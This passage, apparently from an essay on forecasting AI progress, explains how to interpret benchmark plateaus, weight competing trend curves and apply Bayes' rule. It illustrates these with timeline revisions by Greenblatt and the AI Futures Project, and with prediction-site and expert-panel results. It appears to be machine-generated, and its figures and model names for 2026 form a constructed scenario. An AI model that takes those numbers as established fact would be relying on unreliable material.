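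| Forecast | Weak elicitation | Strong elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench, January 2026 | 55% | 66% |
| Date of 90% on SWE-bench Verified | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Date of 90% on Cybench | June 2027 | December 2026 |

On SWE-bench Verified, changing the setup moves the forecast date by 22 months, even with the same models. The gap is much smaller on Cybench, which Pimpale and colleagues attribute to how little people had tried to improve Cybench scores at the time. A small gap can therefore reflect a lack of effort to raise scores.

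In February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, six points below the strong-elicitation forecast. Treating this shortfall as a sign of slowing would have been a mistake, because Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% that spring. The predicted date for reaching 90% was almost right, and the actual date fell well within the forecast's 95% interval of October 2025 to September 2027.

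Some of that success was luck. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that a perfect model would score 100%, but OpenAI's audit implied a ceiling of about 84%. Both the 87% and the 90% are above that ceiling, so the forecast was nearly right only because Mythos also passed tasks that the auditors considered faulty.

The weak-elicitation forecast was probably much too low. METR found that Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in a plain loop as in Anthropic's coding product, which suggests that newer models depend less on elaborate scaffolds for this kind of work. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves mostly to models from before the shift to reasoning models, and warned that the shift could make even their strong-elicitation forecast too cautious. Checking the forecast properly would require running 2026 models in the original scaffold with the original limits.

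Keeping two forecasts makes a stall easier to interpret. If scores level off in the fixed simple setup but not on the leaderboards, only the weak-elicitation forecast should change.

### Weighting several curves

A forecaster with several plausible curves can combine them, weighting each by how well it predicted results that were not used to fit it.

Pimpale and colleagues tested six methods using expanding-window validation, which Epoch AI later used too. They split 38 models into four groups by release date and measured the errors on the best models in each new group. Some methods predicted scores directly from the release date or training compute. Others used Elo or PC-1 (a single number that summarises a model's results on many benchmarks) as an intermediate step. The last column shows each method's weight, which is proportional to one divided by its squared error, a common rule for combining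 forecasts.

| Method | Typical error | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Date, through PC-1 | 8.2 points | 29% |
| Date, through Elo | 9.5 points | 22% |
| Compute, through PC-1 | 10.5 points | 18% |
| Compute, directly | 11.9 points | 14% |
| Date, directly | 12.5 points | 13% |
| Compute, through Elo | 19.7 points | 5% |

The best of the six methods receives less than a third of the weight. Using it alone would ignore the other five, several of which did nearly as well on a handful of leading models. The weighting rule assumes that the methods make independent mistakes, but they share the same data, so an average of all six is less reliable than it looks.

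How far ahead the test forecasts reach also matters. Some test periods in this study were only two months long. Epoch AI measured errors over the next three, six, nine and 12 months in its 2026 study of acceleration, which is better, but a curve that predicts well for six months may still predict badly over five years. Weights from short tests should therefore be closer to equal for longer-range forecasts.

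A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to update the weight on each curve when new results arrive. If two curves have equal weight and a new model's score was twice as likely under one as under the other, the weights become 67% and 33%. After a stall, this changes the forecast less abruptly than dropping the exponential and adopting an S-curve.

An average arrival date has no meaning if one of the curves levels off for good, because there is then some probability that the trend never reaches the milestone. For example, one of the four curves in the early 2026 reanalysis of METR's data almost never reaches a time horizon of one month. A forecaster who weighted the four curves equally would give about a 25% chance that the trend never gets there. A forecast is clearer if it gives the probability of reaching the milestone by each of several dates.

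Weights also can't correct a mistake that all the curves share. The fastest of those four reaches a one-month horizon in November 2027 on average. A working month is about 167 hours, or two doublings beyond the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach that horizon in spring 2027, before the average date of any of the four. This comparison is rough because it uses two sets of tasks, but a careful forecaster would reserve some weight for a curve outside these four.

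### Greenblatt's revision after GPT-5

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains in detail how he revised his probabilities for AI that can fully automate AI research and development. At the start of 2025, he put the chance of this by the start of 2029 at about 25%. After GPT-5, he lowered it to about 15%. He lowered his estimate for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

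Forecasters should revise a forecast according to how results compare with what they expected, so even steady progress can be a reason to expect a later date. By one forecaster's figures, time horizons doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the whole record. He still moved his forecast later because he had seen fairly good arguments that growth in 2025 would be much faster than that, with horizons of perhaps eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours.

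The size of the change also seems reasonable. Going from 25% to 15% multiplies the odds by about 0.53, which treats the year's evidence as roughly twice as likely if automation does not come by 2029 as if it does. Going from 50% to 45% requires a ratio of only 1.2. The second ratio is smaller because the absence of a burst of fast progress is stronger evidence about the next three years than about the next seven.

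One reader asked whether this put too much weight on one model, since OpenAI might have wanted GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as strong as possible. According to a reply on the Redwood Research blog, the change in forecast mostly didn't come from GPT-5, whose release was just an occasion to write up the year.

Greenblatt's forecast of the pace was less accurate. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the following two years. On METR's enlarged set of tasks, that would have taken GPT-5's 214 minutes to about 18 hours by September 2026. Astra's reported horizon of a working week is more than twice as long and implies a doubling time of about 112 days. He had calculated that horizons would need to double every 96 days to reach 80% reliability on one-month tasks by the start of 2028, and gave this a chance of about 25%. The 50% horizon has since doubled at a rate closer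 to every 96 days than to his central estimate of 170.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later after publishing AI 2027 in 2025, then moved them earlier three times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

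Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their forecasts partly because of measurements. METR had tested new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and its new task suite showed a faster trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would require from three years to one year, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace, so perhaps a third of his 18-month revision came from this one judgment. The judgment may have been good, but it has the same weakness as lengthening a forecast because GPT-5 was disappointing, and METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was very imprecise.

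The August update changed the methods but hardly moved the forecast dates. Then METR published its study of Anthropic. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's earlier median was about 2030.

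They calculated that AI was now speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which is roughly 80% of METR's estimated gain. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026. To revise the forecast, they kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 speedup. In those, the median arrival date for the researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because growth between the two months was then less steep. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

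Keeping only the matching simulations is a form of Bayes' rule, but it assumes that the model's structure is right and only its settings were wrong. A result that had less than a 4% chance under the model is also evidence against that structure. Suppose there was a 10% chance of a structural fault, and that a speedup of 1.7 had a 30% chance of occurring if the structure was wrong. After the METR report, the chance of a structural fault would be 45%. Lifland and colleagues looked for such faults but reached no strong conclusions, and their final forecasts don't rely only on the filtered model.

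They also matched the simulations to a single value, while METR's plausible range for the overall pace was 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, the part due to AI would be about 1.24. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so that value would have called for almost no revision. Weighting each simulation by how well it fits the whole range would give a less precise date and probably change the forecast less.

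If METR is right, a large change was justified, because the result contradicted what the forecasters had expected. But moving their median by three years still seems too much for one study of one company, with most of the best evidence redacted, unless other evidence accounted for much of the change. The forecasters say it did, though the METR report was the largest single influence.

Mowshowitz thinks people made mistakes in both directions. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline. He also argues that many of these revisions were months late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described the speedup. He thinks part of November's large change made up for earlier changes that had been too small.

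Mother Jones collects several alarmed statements by well-known forecasters from the same weeks. Readers should be careful about counting each one as separate evidence, because if five people shorten their forecasts after reading the same report, the report is still one piece of evidence.

### Prediction sites and expert panels

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's median dates for general AI have at times moved later while benchmark scores were rising. Part of such a shift can come simply from time passing without the event. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening this year, 15% in each of the next two years and 10% in the fourth. The median is the end of the third year. If this year passes without the event and the forecaster only rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%, the median moves to the end of the fourth year.

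A median forecast date that moves later by up to a year for each year that passes may not reflect any belief in a slowdown. A larger move needs a reason, and the wording of the question can be one. For example, Metaculus's question on weakly general AI requires a single system that can do several specific things, including play the old video game Montezuma's Revenge, so a better score on programming tests does little to meet its criteria.

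In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, gave a 2.3% chance that it would happen by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores.

The specialists had given that result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters had, which is a reason to trust the specialists somewhat more on similar questions. The result badly surprised both groups, so both had reason to move their other forecasts of mathematical scores earlier. It is less clear how far to move a forecast for general AI, which requires much more than solving hard problems with checkable answers.

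### A working procedure

The checks below are ordered from least to most effort. Several can make the rest unnecessary by showing that the plateau would have appeared whether or not progress had slowed.

1. Write down the forecast, the current probability of a slowdown, and how likely a flat stretch of this length would be with and without one. Do this before reading other people's explanations. It is very hard to judge afterwards how surprising something was.

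2. Compare the stretch with earlier gaps between record-setting models and with the error in the scores. If gaps this long have been common, or the error could hide a normal gain, leave the forecast alone.

3. Read the questions that the best models still fail. If few of them are sound, or the suite has no tasks long enough to defeat the best models, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Wait for results from a harder test.

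4. Run the newest model again with a much larger token budget and a current scaffold, and run an older model in the same way. Count refusals and disqualified attempts separately. If the newest model now pulls ahead as far as the old trend predicted, the stall came from the setup and the forecast should stay where it was. If both improve by the same amount, forecasts of what users can do should move earlier, while the flat stretch remains as evidence about the models.

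5. Look for the same stall in a measure that someone built in a different way, preferably on another kind of work. If only one measure is flat, move only the forecast for that kind of task. Naam would put companies' data on their own work ahead of the published charts, and for a forecast about jobs or research that is sensible where such data exist.

6. Check the inputs and the release schedule. Slower growth in compute or spending makes a lasting slowdown more likely. If companies have finished stronger models and are holding them back, forecasts of public access should move later, but forecasts of capability should not.

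7. Multiply the starting odds by the likelihood ratio that is left. In the invented example, one sound flat measure raises the chance of halved growth from 15% to 37%. If a second measure is also flat, and adds a ratio of 2 after allowing for what the two have in common, the chance becomes 54%. Only then does halved growth become the more likely case and the median date move by years.

8. Shift the weights of the curves instead of replacing one with another, and publish probabilities for several dates. Add the result that would reverse the change. For example, if the next two leading models land on the old trend line, the probability of a slowdown should go back to where it started or lower.
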